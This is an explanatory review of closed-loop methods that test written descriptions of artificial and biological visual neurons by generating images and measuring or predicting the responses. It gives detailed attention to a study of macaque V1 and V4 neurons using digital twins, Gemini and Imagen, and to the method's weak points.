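# Testing descriptions of visual units by generating images and checking the responses

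## The loop and its parts

Vision researchers often use a short phrase, such as "faces" or "vertical edges", to describe what a single neuron responds to. The neuron may be in an artificial network that classifies photographs or in a monkey's visual cortex. In either case, researchers can now test the description directly by giving it to an image generator and checking whether the neuron responds to the resulting images.

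Ji, Hu and colleagues (*Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, 2026) ran this test on ResNet-18, a widely used image classifier. They found the photographs that most strongly activated neuron 162 in the second-to-last layer and derived two descriptions from them, "curly dense coat" and "small round beards". They then used an image generator to make new pictures from each description. The neuron activated strongly for 98% of the curly-coat pictures and 26% of the beard pictures, so the researchers concluded that the beard description might be wrong.

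Ji and colleagues count a response as strong if it reaches a level that only the top 1% of photographs in their reference collection reached. An ordinary photograph therefore passes about one time in a hundred, so 26% seems less of a failure than it first appears. Beards do activate neuron 162 to some extent, perhaps because they share some of the curliness of the coats. The test clearly ranks the two descriptions, but interpreting the lower score takes judgement.

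### Units, responses and descriptions

The *unit* being described can be an artificial neuron, a biological neuron or a voxel, which is a small volume of brain that a scanner measures as a single point. A unit's *response* to an image is a number. For an artificial neuron, it is the neuron's output, also called its activation. Some artificial neurons output a grid of values, one for each part of the image, which researchers commonly average. For a biological neuron, the response is a measure of how much it fires while the animal looks at the image. For a voxel, it is the change in blood oxygenation that functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) detects.

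A *feature hypothesis*, or "description" for short, is a testable written account of what a unit responds to. For example, "curly dense coat" is testable because it is clear which images would match it, but "processes texture information" is not, because almost any image would match.

The loop uses a *text-to-image generator*, which draws an image from a written prompt. A *test image* is an image the generator draws from a feature hypothesis in order to test that hypothesis. For biological units, the loop also uses a *predictive model*, which takes an image and predicts how the unit would respond to it. Artificial units don't need a predictive model because their responses can be computed directly.

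### One turn of the loop

The loop starts with a description, usually based on the unit's *most activating images*, the images in an existing collection to which it responds most strongly. Ji and colleagues took the top 20 for each neuron and cropped each one to the region that activated the neuron most. They grouped similar crops and matched each group to phrases from a fixed list, using a model that scores how well a text fits a picture. One neuron can therefore get several descriptions. Other researchers have a language model write the description freely.

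Next the generator makes each test image from random noise, so the same prompt gives a different image every time. *LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) also varied the camera angle and lighting in the prompt. The aim is for the test images to share the described feature and as little else as possible.

The researcher then measures the unit's response to each test image and compares it with a baseline. A raw activation of 7, for example, is hard to interpret without knowing how the unit responds to other images. Many studies therefore run *control images*, which are unrelated to the hypothesis, alongside the test images. *CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, 2024), an early general version of the method, used natural photographs of random subjects as controls. It scored each description partly by *AUC*, the chance that a random test image drives the unit more strongly than a random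 control image. A worthless description would get an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect one would get 1. The figures for neuron 162 are *activation rates*, the share of test images that drive the unit above a set threshold.

Finally, the researcher keeps, drops or revises the description. Ji and colleagues drop any description whose activation rate is below the average. In *LINE*, a language model uses the scores of the descriptions so far to propose another, and the loop repeats.

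### Why the old images are not enough

The test needs newly generated pictures because the top photographs cannot distinguish between descriptions drawn from them. If a researcher checks "small round beards" against the photographs that suggested it, the phrase will fit, but so will "curly dense coat", which came from the same photographs.

Features also tend to occur together in photographs. A curly coat usually appears on a dog, along with a wet nose and a lawn. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) gives this as a reason to synthesise images, which can separate the causes of a neuron's activity from "things that merely correlate with the causes". In one of its examples, a synthesised image suggested that a unit responded to the top of a dog's head, with both eyes visible. A more varied set included some images without eyes, so Olah and colleagues widened their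 first guess to fur texture. Photographs from the dataset broadly supported the new guess, including one of a spoon whose texture and colour resembled dog fur.

In that case existing photographs did serve as a check, because the guess had not come from them. The test images must be independent of the images behind the description, so in principle a second batch of photographs would do. But nobody has a labelled collection for every phrase that a language model might write, which is the reason Kopf and colleagues gave for using a generator.

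They also complained that the most activating images show only the extreme top of a unit's range. A description can match these images well and still be a poor guide to how the unit responds to others. The top images may also lack an obvious theme. *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*, a study of visual cortex, describes a neuron that responds strongly to a centipede, a truck and a bridge. A person could always write a phrase that fits all three perfectly.

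New images can test whether the phrase correctly predicts the unit's response. Ji and colleagues describe this as intervening rather than observing, because the experimenter puts the feature into the picture and sees how the unit responds. The intervention is imperfect because the generator also learned from photographs. If curly coats appeared with dogs in its training data, it will tend to draw dogs when asked for curly coats. Ji and colleagues concede that the training data may still influence their test images.

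### Computed, predicted and measured responses

How far anyone can trust a result depends heavily on where the responses come from.

The researcher computes an artificial unit's response by running the network on an image and reading off the unit's activation, which is the same every time. *LINE* needs only these activations from the network. The responses are exact, so if a description of an artificial neuron wrongly passes the test, the error lies in the images or the scoring.

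An animal can view only a limited number of images in a recording session. In *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*, Karantzas, Franke and colleagues (2026) showed macaques between 7,500 and 15,000 different images per session, too few to search through everything a neuron might respond to. So they built *digital twins*. A digital twin is a predictive model that researchers fit to the recorded responses of particular neurons and then use in their place. Theirs has a core, shared by all the neurons, that turns an image into visual features, and a separate readout for each neuron that turns those features into a predicted response. With the twins they could screen 1.2 million images.

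The twins' responses are predictions, so Karantzas and colleagues tested the twins on images they had kept out of the fitting. They continued only with neurons whose predicted and average measured responses correlated above 0.4. In V4, a middle stage of the visual cortex, 205 of 394 neurons met that standard. Biologists call work on a model's predicted responses *in silico* and work on the living brain's measured responses *in vivo*. In *Letting the Neural Code Speak*, Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026) tested their descriptions of macaque neurons entirely in silico.

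Researchers then record from the brain again to measure its response to the new images. Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, recorded from mice on one day, trained a predictive model overnight, and showed the mice the resulting synthetic images the next day while recording from the same neurons. Because measured responses are noisy, such experiments show an image many times or average over many images. *NeuroVolve* (2025) reports that images generated to target the amygdala, a region outside the visual system, produced fMRI activity in new human participants that was consistent with the predictions.

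Antonello, Singh and colleagues (2024) show the gap between prediction and measurement most clearly, using text in place of images. In *Generative causal testing to bridge data-driven models and scientific theories*, they wrote short explanations, such as "food preparation", of what kind of language drives a voxel. A language model turned each explanation into sentences, and the researchers checked that these drove the predictive model. They noted that success there did not guarantee a match with the brain, so they put three people back in the scanner to read new stories with a paragraph for each voxel. Of 51 voxels, all chosen because the model predicted them well, 41 responded more to their own paragraph than to the others. The predictive model alone would not have revealed the other ten, which could reflect wrong explanations or noisy scans, though we cannot tell which from the count.

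Some studies combine predicted and measured responses. In *From Activation to Specificity*, Golbari, Wasserman and colleagues (2026) predict how voxels would respond to generated images, then check their findings against scans of people looking at photographs. The participants did not see the generated images, so the measured evidence concerns only the photographs.

### Where the method came from

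Early automatic methods described units using existing image labels. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) assembled a collection of images labeled down to the pixel, so that a black pixel on a cat's front leg carried the labels "cat", "leg" and "black". For each unit, they looked for the label whose regions best overlapped the regions that activated it. If a unit's feature is not on the list of labels, this method can only assign the nearest wrong one. Kopf and colleagues recount that later methods allowed logical combinations of labels and then free text, but were hard to compare because each used its own standard of success.

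Another line of work used no descriptions. In 2009, Dumitru Erhan and colleagues introduced the core idea of starting from an image of random noise and adjusting it step by step to raise the unit's response. Neuroscientists who do this with a predictive model call the result the *most exciting image* (MEI), an image optimised to drive a unit as strongly as possible. The method is not limited to a particular collection of photographs or list of labels. Without constraints, however, it tends to produce high-frequency noise that excites an artificial network but shows nothing recognisable, and a person still has to work out what even a good result shows. Text-to-image generators made it possible to combine the two lines of work. Kopf and colleagues could generate images from the descriptions produced by several labelling methods and score all the descriptions on the same scale.

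### Two meanings of "closed loop"

Nearly everyone in this field describes their work as a closed loop, but they do not all mean the same thing. In the weaker sense, the loop closes when images generated from a description are tested on the unit the description came from, and each description goes through this process once. Ji and colleagues use the term this way, since their "closed-loop verification" discards bad descriptions without revising them. Lad and colleagues also call their test closed-loop, but they say that the description is "not iteratively refined" and, later in the same paper, that the whole pipeline runs in an "open-loop manner".

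In the stronger sense of "closed loop", the result of one test shapes the next description, as in *LINE*, much as a scientist changes a hypothesis after a failed experiment. Ding and colleagues write that they "closed the loop", meaning that they took the model's images back to the animal. This is the weaker sense, with a measured response. Readers therefore can't tell from the term alone whether anyone revised the description or whether a brain was involved.

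### Three links that can break

Three links connect the written description to the final verdict. One runs from the description to the image. If the generator draws a poodle every time someone asks for a curly, dense coat, the test measures the unit's response to poodles rather than to the coat itself. A correct description can also fail because the images don't show the feature, and a wrong one can pass because of something the generator added.

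The link from image to response is reliable for an artificial unit. A digital twin may predict the wrong response, because researchers fit it to photographs and then use it to predict responses to a different kind of image. When researchers measure the responses in experiments, the risk is noise.

A wrong or incomplete description can pass the test even when the pictures match it and the responses are measured exactly. This is called a *false confirmation*. Suppose neuron 162 responds to anything tightly curled, including carpets and wood shavings. "Curly dense coat" would still score 98%, but its *coverage*, the share of what drives the unit that the description accounts for, would be low. Testing more pictures of curly coats would not reveal this. Or suppose the neuron responds to dogs' faces, which happen to appear in most of the pictures. To detect this, a researcher can make *counterfactual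 edits*, copies of the images with the described feature removed and as little else changed as possible, and see whether the response drops. Such comparisons measure *specificity*, which is how much more strongly the unit responds to the described feature than to related images without it. Golbari and colleagues designed their method to address this problem, because a strong response to pictures of a thing does not show that the thing caused it.

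## A complete run on macaque V1 and V4 neurons

Lad and colleagues ran the whole test on 643 neurons in areas V1 and V4 of macaque visual cortex. For each neuron, they turned its most activating images into a paragraph of English, then generated new images from that paragraph. Neuroscientists have a good account of what V1 neurons respond to but a much less complete one for V4, so V1 serves as a check on the method.

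V1, the primary visual cortex, is the first part of the cortex to process signals from the eyes. A V1 neuron responds only to a small patch of the visual field, its *receptive field*, where it responds mainly to edges or stripes at a particular angle. A *Gabor function*, a formula for a patch of stripes that fades out towards its borders, describes many V1 neurons well. It has only a few settings, including orientation (the angle of the stripes), spatial frequency (how fine they are) and phase (where the light and dark bands fall).

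V4 is a middle stage in the ventral stream, the route through the cortex that handles form and object recognition. It takes input from V1 and a neighbouring area, V2, and sends output to the inferotemporal cortex, where some neurons respond to faces. *Integrative characterization of the topography of V4 neural codes* (2025) reports that V4 neurons encode shape, texture and depth as well as colour, which biologists once thought was V4's main role. *Hierarchical feature binding in a spiking neural network model* gives the example of V4 neurons that respond to the way an object's outline curves. No single formula covers all these preferences. Lad and colleagues wanted to see whether ordinary language could describe V4 neurons the way Gabor functions describe those in V1.

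### Building the twins

The responses came from recordings that Karantzas and colleagues describe. In each trial, a macaque kept its gaze on a small red dot while 15 images appeared one after another, each for 120 milliseconds. A thin probe in the cortex recorded the neurons' electrical spikes. A V1 neuron's response to an image is the number of spikes it fired between 40 and 160 milliseconds after the image appeared. For V4 neurons, counting started at 60 milliseconds because signals take longer to reach V4. The V1 sessions used only greyscale images, while the V4 sessions used both colour and greyscale.

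The shared core of each digital twin is an existing network trained to classify photographs. For V1, the researchers used the first layer of ConvNeXt and adjusted it to fit the recordings. For V4, they used a deeper layer of ResNet-50, a larger relative of the ResNet-18 classifier, and left it unchanged. Each neuron's readout learns where the neuron's receptive field lies in the image and how much weight to give each network feature there. The researchers trained five versions of each model and averaged their predictions.

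With the same accuracy cut-off, a correlation of 0.4, Lad and colleagues kept 438 neurons in V1 and 205 in V4. They report that the 438 were 84% of the V1 neurons recorded, while Karantzas and colleagues kept 443 of 453, or 98%. The counts differ by only five neurons, but the percentages can't both describe the same set of recordings.

The V4 figure matters more because the cut-off removed almost half of the neurons recorded there. Karantzas and colleagues think this is partly because V4 tuning is more complex and partly because the model leaves out things such as the outer parts of each picture and the images shown just before it. The V4 percentages below therefore cover only neurons that this kind of model can predict. The neurons it predicts badly may well be harder to describe too.

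### Finding the images at both ends

The 1.2 million photographs for the screening came from ImageNet, a public collection. Before the screening, the researchers masked each photograph to leave only the region around the receptive fields, and scaled them all to the same overall contrast. Without the scaling, a high-contrast photograph could rank above a low-contrast one regardless of what it showed.

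For each neuron, they took the 15 photographs with the strongest predicted responses. The top photographs for one V4 neuron, the paper's running example, shared a prominent, high-contrast, eye-like feature.

They also took the 15 photographs with the weakest predicted responses. Many neurons in V1 and V4 fire at a steady rate even when the screen is grey, and some images push them below that rate, so it makes sense to ask what those images share. Other neurons stay nearly silent for most images, so their bottom 15 are close to an arbitrary selection.

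Lad and colleagues separated the two kinds by measuring the skewness of each neuron's responses, or how lopsided their distribution is. A neuron with thousands of near-zero responses and a few very strong ones has high skewness. They looked for suppressing features only in neurons with a skewness below 2, which left 343 in V1 and 166 in V4. They call this cut-off pragmatic because the neurons form a continuum with no gap at 2.

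Karantzas and colleagues had checked the twin's predictions of weak responses against real recordings. For each neuron, they picked the test image that the twin predicted would give the weakest response and looked up the neuron's measured response to it. That response was typically below the resting rate in neurons below the cut-off, but it could fall almost anywhere in the neuron's range in the sparse neurons above it. The recordings therefore give some support to the predictions of suppression, but only for the neurons where Lad and colleagues used those predictions.

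### From photographs to captions

Lad and colleagues had Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro describe each of the 15 top photographs separately, so that a language model could then compare the descriptions. This is easier than comparing the photographs directly. Models that take in both pictures and text are bad at finding what a set of photographs shares, particularly when the shared feature is something like a contour that has no everyday name. They also tend to focus more on what an object is than on its exact shape.

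These captions are much longer than ordinary ones. The researchers told Gemini to write one paragraph "as if someone must recreate the image from your words alone". It had to give precise shades, materials, textures, lighting, distances, overlaps and proportions, leave out interpretation, and ignore the black circular mask.

Anything a caption omits is lost to every later step, so the researchers checked the captions by turning them back into images. They gave each caption to Imagen 4.0, Google's text-to-image generator, and compared the result with the original photograph using DINOv3, a vision model that turns images into lists of numbers that are similar for images that look alike. The reconstructions were much closer to their own originals than to 100 randomly chosen photographs. A rainbow lorikeet had suitable plumage and posture, a German shepherd looked like its breed and stood in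 the right position, and a car wheel was still orange.

Random photographs are an easy comparison, though. Even a caption that said only "a rainbow lorikeet on a branch" would probably produce an image closer to the original than to a random photograph of a truck. The check shows that the captions carry the main content of the pictures. It is weaker evidence that they keep the exact angle of an edge or the fineness of a pattern, which V1 neurons depend on.

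### From captions to a feature hypothesis

Gemini next read the captions of a neuron's 15 top photographs and condensed them into one paragraph, the neuron's feature hypothesis. The prompt required it to cover:

- the features that consistently drive the neuron
- what can vary without much effect, such as the object's identity, the lighting or the background
- how the features are arranged, including their size, placement and orientation
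- the colours of the feature and its background, and whether one is consistently lighter than the other
- roughly how much of the frame the feature fills, and where it sits

The researchers wanted descriptions in concrete visual terms rather than categories. For a neuron like the eye-like one, that meant "a glossy, dark spherical form with a bright specular highlight" (the small bright reflection on a shiny surface) rather than "an eye". A generator asked for an eye will add lids, lashes and probably a face, and any of these might drive the neuron. The longer description also predicts that the neuron would respond to a marble or a wet berry.

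For neurons below the skewness cut-off, Gemini wrote a second hypothesis from the captions of the 15 least activating photographs. The first hypothesis is called excitatory and the second suppressive.

The prompt described the unit only as a neuron "in a vision model", without mentioning that it came from a monkey. It also included an example answer about a dark object that fills 20–60% of the image on a pale background. Such a specific example could pull other descriptions towards dark shapes on light backgrounds. An illustrative hypothesis in the methods section, about dark rounded objects "against light, desaturated backgrounds", has almost the same wording. Lad and colleagues developed the prompt by trial and error on a small set of V4 neurons set aside for this, and say they did not systematically study how much the results depend on it.

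The V1 hypotheses mostly described oriented edges, spatial frequency and contrast polarity (which side of an edge is light and which is dark). Decades of experiments had already found these properties in V1. Lad and colleagues count this as a positive control, since recovering known answers is a reason to trust the method when the answer isn't known.

The control is real but fairly weak, because part of this vocabulary was built into the set-up. The prompt asked for orientation and polarity by name, and the V1 images had no colour. But the same prompt produced combinations of form, colour and texture for V4 neurons, so the photographs clearly shaped what Gemini wrote. A stricter control would compare the angle in each V1 description with the neuron's preferred angle, measured by showing it stripes. The researchers note that the descriptions contained no new kinds of tuning in either area.

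### Fifteen new images and a spatial search

To test a hypothesis, the researchers had Gemini turn it into 15 prompts for new images. Each prompt had to keep the size and colour of the described feature and vary the properties that could vary under the hypothesis. If the hypothesis included a range of sizes, the prompt had to use the smallest. Imagen 4.0 generated one square image per prompt, with an instruction to leave out text, numbers and labels. That comes to about 17,000 test images across both areas and both kinds of hypothesis.

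For the eye-like neuron, Imagen produced round, glossy forms with bright highlights, set in skin-like or other organic textures. They resembled the neuron's top photographs, but did not fully reflect the many background colours the neuron tolerates, so the test was somewhat narrower than the neuron's actual range.

To drive a neuron, an image must show the right feature in the right place, at the right size and at the right angle. The hypotheses often got these details wrong or left them out, because vision-language models are poor at precise spatial relations. The generator also cannot draw stripes at the exact angle that a given V1 neuron prefers. Stripes at the wrong angle may produce hardly any response, so a correct description could fail for this reason alone.

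Lad and colleagues dealt with this by making many altered copies of every test image. They combined three changes, known together as affine transformations:

- a rotation by any angle, from 0° up to a full turn
- a shift of up to 1.5% of the image's width or height
- an enlargement or reduction of up to 10%

Where a rotation or shift left a gap at the border, they filled it by mirroring the nearby part of the image. They ran all the copies through the twin and kept the one with the highest predicted response, or the lowest if the hypothesis was suppressive.

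The shifts and size changes are tiny. The V4 twin takes an image of 100 by 100 pixels, so the largest shift is 1.5 pixels, too small to correct for a feature drawn in the wrong corner. The rotation matters more. The researchers allowed full rotation because of V1 and applied it to V4 to keep the procedure the same in both areas.

Allowing full rotation limits what the V1 control can show. Suppose a V1 neuron prefers horizontal edges but its hypothesis is "vertical edges". The generator draws vertical edges, the search rotates them by 90°, the twin predicts a strong response, and the wrong hypothesis passes. The test can therefore confirm that edges of some kind drive the neuron, but not the angle in the description, which is a large part of what there is to describe in V1.

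The generated images produced extreme responses before the search and more extreme ones after it. The search helped less in V1 than in V4, even though the full rotation was included because V1 neurons are sharply tuned to orientation. Lad and colleagues interpret this as a sign that language is too coarse to describe V1 features. They could be right, since rotating an image won't help if its stripes are too wide for the neuron.

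### The results

To score each neuron, the researchers took its best test image after the search and ranked the predicted response to it among the predicted responses to the 1.2 million photographs. An excitatory hypothesis at the 95th percentile produced an image with a higher predicted response than 95% of the photographs. For comparison, they applied the same rotations, shifts and scalings to randomly chosen photographs, and the last column of the table shows the results. The comparison is fair only if the random photographs had as many chances to succeed as the generated images.

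| Area | Hypothesis | Response needed | Neurons | Reached by generated images | Reached by random images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V4 | Excitatory | Above 90th percentile | 205 | 99.5% | 33.2% |
| V4 | Excitatory | Above 95th percentile | 205 | 96.1% | 8.8% |
| V4 | Excitatory | Above 99th percentile | 205 | 84.4% | 0.0% |
| V4 | Suppressive | Below 10th percentile | 166 | 99.4% | 45.2% |
| V4 | Suppressive | Below 5th percentile | 166 | 97.6% | 13.3% |
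| V4 | Suppressive | Below 1st percentile | 166 | 78.9% | 0.0% |
| V1 | Excitatory | Above 90th percentile | 438 | 98.4% | 43.1% |
| V1 | Excitatory | Above 95th percentile | 438 | 96.1% | 8.1% |
| V1 | Excitatory | Above 99th percentile | 438 | 80.6% | 0.7% |
| V1 | Suppressive | Below 10th percentile | 343 | 59.5% | 43.8% |
| V1 | Suppressive | Below 5th percentile | 343 | 56.6% | 23.5% |
| V1 | Suppressive | Below 1st percentile | 343 | 47.8% | 4.0% |

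The excitatory hypotheses did well in both areas. In V4, 197 of the 205 neurons had at least one test image above the 95th percentile, and 173 had one above the 99th. Random photographs reached the 99th percentile for none of the V4 neurons and for about three of the 438 V1 neurons. The descriptions must therefore contain some information about what drives these neurons, because the search alone doesn't explain the result.

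The 90th percentile is much less informative. Random photographs reached it for a third of V4 neurons and more than two-fifths of V1 neurons, because the search could rotate and slightly shift them until one version reached the threshold.

Even the stricter thresholds are easier to reach than they may sound. Each hypothesis is based on the 15 photographs, out of 1.2 million, that drew the strongest responses. An image above the 95th percentile can still rank below about 60,000 photographs, and one above the 99th can rank below about 12,000. Lad and colleagues acknowledge that their images reach the same tail of the distribution as the original photographs, though not necessarily the same level of response. They suggest comparing the two sets of responses directly for each neuron. Until someone does, a hypothesis that captured half of what the eye-like neuron responds to could get the same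 score as one that captured all of it.

### Why suppression was harder to describe in V1

The suppressive hypotheses worked as well as the excitatory ones in V4 but much less well in V1. For 43% of the V1 neurons tested, none of the 15 images came below the 5th percentile, even after the search.

Most of these failures were not near misses. Moving the threshold from the 5th percentile to the 10th adds only three percentage points, while random photographs gain twenty and almost catch up. Nearly half of the neurons got below the 1st percentile. The hypotheses seem to have worked very well for some neurons and failed outright for others. If they had been vague in general, many of the scores would have been middling.

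Lad and colleagues offer two explanations and call both speculative. The first is that many different patterns may suppress the same V1 neuron. If a neuron prefers fine vertical stripes, then coarse stripes, horizontal stripes, or the same stripes with light and dark swapped might each suppress it. A one-paragraph description that tries to cover all of these patterns could fail to describe any of them.

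Data from Karantzas and colleagues give this some support. They found that the images that suppress a V1 neuron can differ from its preferred images in orientation, spatial frequency, phase and texture all at once. Their simulations of textbook V1 cells did not reproduce this pattern. A simulated *simple cell*, which responds to stripes in one exact position, responded least to the same stripes with the light and dark bands shifted. A simulated *complex cell*, which responds to the stripes wherever they fall, had no coherent set of suppressing images.

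But for 281 of the 315 real V1 neurons, the suppressing images resembled one another significantly more than they resembled random images. The count for the most activating images was only slightly higher, at 293. So for most of these neurons, the suppressing images had some common look to describe. However, Karantzas and colleagues measured resemblance with DreamSim, a model trained on human judgements of similarity, and they consider it a better match for V4 than for V1.

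The second explanation is that V1 features are too fine to describe in words. Few people write down the exact angle and spacing of a set of stripes. Lad and colleagues can't say whether the problem is the text the models learned from, the models' ability to read and draw such details, or language itself.

This explanation, as they develop it, doesn't fit their own results well. They suggest that many different images suppress a V1 neuron while only a narrow set excites it, so an imprecise drawing would fail to excite the neuron but could still suppress it. The random photographs are consistent with this, since they reached the bottom 5% for 23.5% of V1 neurons and the top 5% for only 8.1%. But imprecision should then have hurt the excitatory hypotheses more, and those succeeded for 96.1% of neurons. The first explanation fits the all-or-nothing pattern better, because a muddled paragraph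 would fail completely for some neurons and have no effect on others. Testing it would require sorting each neuron's suppressing images into groups and describing each group separately.

### Whether similar neurons stay similar

Descriptions could score highly for each neuron and still miss differences between neurons. Karantzas and colleagues found that an image that strongly drives one neuron often strongly drives many others in the same area, so a generic description might score highly for several neurons with different preferences. To check for this, Lad and colleagues also tested whether neurons with similar preferences still looked similar, and those with different preferences still looked different, after the preferences were put into words and turned back into images.

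The technique, *representational similarity analysis*, has three steps. First, the researchers gave each neuron a profile: the average response of the whole population to that neuron's most activating photographs. Second, they correlated the profiles of every pair of neurons, which made 20,910 pairs for the 205 neurons in V4. The correlation would be high for two neurons that prefer eye-like patterns, and low for one that prefers eye-like patterns and one that prefers grids. Third, they repeated both steps with the images generated from the hypotheses and correlated the new pair similarities with the old ones. A result of 1 would mean that the loop preserved the pattern of similarities perfectly, and 0 would mean that it preserved none of it.

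The correlation was 0.49 in V4 and 0.25 in V1. Lad and colleagues give 0.52 for V4 on their project page, but 0.49 in the paper. They shuffled the neurons' labels 10,000 times to see what chance would produce. In 95% of the shuffles, the correlation was no higher than about 0.02 in V4 and 0.03 in V1, so both results are far above chance. Squaring the correlations shows that the similarities after the loop account for only about 24% of the variation in the original similarities in V4, and about 6% in V1.

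That result rules out the worst case, in which every neuron received the same all-purpose description, because the generated images would then have been much the same for all neurons and the original pattern would have disappeared. The descriptions could easily still fail to distinguish neighbouring neurons.

The researchers made the same comparison at each stage, which helps show where the loss occurs. They used a language model, Qwen3, to convert captions and hypotheses into lists of numbers, and DINOv3 to do the same for images. Each value below is the correlation with the original pattern of neural similarities.

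| Stage of the loop | V4 | V1 |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 0.52 | 0.62 |
| Captions of those photographs | 0.36 | 0.51 |
| Hypotheses | 0.36 | 0.23 |
| Images generated from the hypotheses | 0.43 | 0.34 |
| Predicted neural responses to those images | 0.49 | 0.25 |

Condensing 15 captions into one paragraph did not lower the correlation in V4, but it cut the correlation in V1 by more than half. Lad and colleagues suggest that the V1 results may be weak because text-to-image generators have difficulty drawing V1 features, and the fall from 0.34 to 0.25 in the last step is consistent with that. But the larger loss came before Imagen generated any images. The captions evidently contained information about V1 neurons that Gemini left out when it wrote the hypotheses, so a better summary might help more than a better generator.

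In both areas, the generated images matched the neural pattern better than the hypotheses they came from, even though the generator had no other information about the neuron. Lad and colleagues describe this as the generator unpacking what the text had compressed. For example, the phrase "glossy dark sphere" implies details of shading and contour that become explicit only in an image. The text was also measured with a language model and the images with a vision model, so part of the gain may come from using a tool made for images.

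The researchers also mapped the V4 neurons, placing those that behave alike close together, and labelled the map with words from the hypotheses. Close neighbours have almost the same labels, which change gradually across the map from eyes and round organic patterns to geometric textures and repeating structures.

### One pass, with no animal

Gemini wrote each hypothesis only once, even for the eight V4 neurons whose images failed to reach the 95th percentile. Lad and colleagues chose a single attempt because a fixed procedure is easy to reproduce and to run on thousands of neurons. Apart from the calls to Google's models, the GPU work took less than an hour on a single card.

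No monkey saw any of the generated images, so the percentages describe the twins' predicted responses. Lad and colleagues give two reasons for trusting these predictions. They dropped the neurons that the twins predicted poorly, and earlier experiments had tested similar twins in living animals. Those experiments mostly confirmed that MEIs drive neurons strongly, but MEIs are unlike the photorealistic scenes that Imagen generates. The captioner, the generator and the twins were also trained on overlapping collections of photographs, so their outputs could match for reasons unrelated to the monkey. The researchers call a test in animals "an essential next step", and add that it would show whether a correlation of 0.4 is a strict enough standard for choosing neurons.

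## Whether the generated images show what the description says

When a unit responds weakly to its test images, either the description is wrong or the generator didn't draw what it describes, and we can't tell which from the response alone.

Zaigrajew and colleagues published every step of one search, for neuron 1255 in a ResNet-50 that classifies scenes. Images of "weightlifting" produced an average activation of 1.46, and images of "pool table" produced 0.88. The language model also proposed "flat surface", a sensible guess given the pool table, but the images generated for that phrase averaged only 0.11. The neuron may not respond to flat surfaces, or the images may not have shown them clearly. The researchers found that, for very abstract phrases, the prompt's wording about camera angle and lighting often overshadowed the phrase itself.

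Kopf and colleagues had the same problem with MILAN, an earlier labelling method that produces phrases such as "white areas", "nothing" and "similar patterns". MILAN's average AUC was 0.65 or lower on every network they tested, and they think this is largely because such phrases are hard to turn into images. They also count this difficulty against the descriptions, since an explanation should be understandable to people. That criticism is fair for "similar patterns", which hardly any image could contradict, but less fair for "white areas", because anyone can pick out the matching images and a unit could well respond to white patches.

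Whether the generated images show what the description says is most doubtful for units in a network's early layers, which respond to colours, edges and textures. Kopf and colleagues found that all the labelling methods they compared tended to score lower on these units. The methods may describe the units badly, or the generator may draw colours and edges badly when the prompt doesn't name an object that has them.

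### Features nobody asked for

A generator must also fill in details the description leaves out, such as the position, background and lighting of "a glossy dark sphere". If it usually puts the sphere in the centre, in sharp contrast against a blurred background, any of those details might activate the unit, and a wrong description could pass the test.

One neuron in a scene-classifying ResNet-18 seems to have been mislabelled because the images showed a colour that the description didn't mention. The search by Zaigrajew and colleagues labelled it "cab" because images of cabs activated it most strongly, followed by images of rapeseed. But when they scored the label on a new set of images, its AUC was 0.57, barely above chance. Another method's label, "yellow", scored 0.84. The neuron probably responds to yellow, and the cabs in the first images were probably yellow. The search used only five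 images per description, so a few yellow cabs would have been enough to produce the wrong label.

Image generators also differ in style. Zaigrajew and colleagues compared three and found that Stable Diffusion 1.5 tended towards plain photorealism, while Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL) and FLUX.1 produced more stylised images, with FLUX.1's the most cinematic. Across 100 neurons, SDXL's best images activated the neurons more strongly than Stable Diffusion 1.5's, but SDXL and FLUX.1 did not differ significantly. SDXL's advantage over Stable Diffusion 1.5 could come from its style or from depicting the descriptions more accurately.

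Kopf and colleagues tested directly whether networks respond differently to generated images than to photographs. They used the output neurons of four image classifiers. Each of these neurons stands for one class, such as "coffee mug", so its correct description is known. For 50 classes, they compared the responses to 50 generated images with the responses to photographs of the same class. The median response was slightly higher for the generated images, but the difference was small compared with how much it varied between classes.

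This gives every description a small advantage, because the control images are photographs. The advantage can't be large for these neurons, since randomly chosen class names got AUCs of only 0.44 to 0.49. But these are output neurons, which respond to whole objects. A unit that responds to shiny highlights or blurred backgrounds could get a much bigger boost from generated images, whatever the images were meant to show.

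The wording of the prompt also affects how closely generated images resemble real photographs. Kopf and colleagues generated images of 50 object classes using two generators, SDXL and Stable Cascade, and five prompts. They then used CLIP, a model that can compare images and texts, to measure how similar the results were to photographs of the same class. "A painting of" scored 0.64 with both generators, while the other four prompts scored between 0.69 and 0.72. Changing the generator made less difference than asking for a painting. "Realistic photo of a close up of" did best with SDXL, but plain "photo of" worked better for scenes, such as those in the Places365 collection.

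These results support using generators for ordinary objects. But two images can have high CLIP similarity because they show the same kind of thing, even if their colours or arrangement differ. The check also needs photographs of each concept, so it covers class names but not the paragraph-long descriptions that Lad and colleagues tested on macaque neurons. And a close-up prompt fills the frame with one large object, a feature that isn't in the description.

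### When the search and the score share a generator

Zaigrajew and colleagues generate images twice, first while LINE searches for a description and again when they score the chosen description with CoSy. Both steps normally use SDXL. If SDXL's images tend to have a feature that happens to activate the neuron, that feature can help a description get chosen and then raise its CoSy score.

To measure this, the researchers switched the search to FLUX.1 and kept SDXL for the scoring. They also used a score that involves no generated images. A model called SigLIP rates how well the description fits each photograph in a dataset, and the score is the correlation between these ratings and the neuron's activations. The table gives averages over six networks.

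| Score | Search with SDXL | Search with FLUX.1 | Best rival method |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC, on SDXL images | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.84 |
| Mean activation difference, on SDXL images | 3.71 | 3.41 | 2.74 |
| Correlation, on photographs | 0.047 | 0.046 | 0.041 |

The *mean activation difference* is the gap between the average responses to test and control images, in standard deviations of the control responses. Both scores on generated images fell when the search and the scoring used different generators. The score on photographs hardly changed, though it should have fallen too if FLUX.1 had led the search to worse descriptions. So sharing a generator had probably raised the scores on generated images. The effect is small compared with LINE's lead over the other methods, and using different generators for the search and the scoring avoids it.

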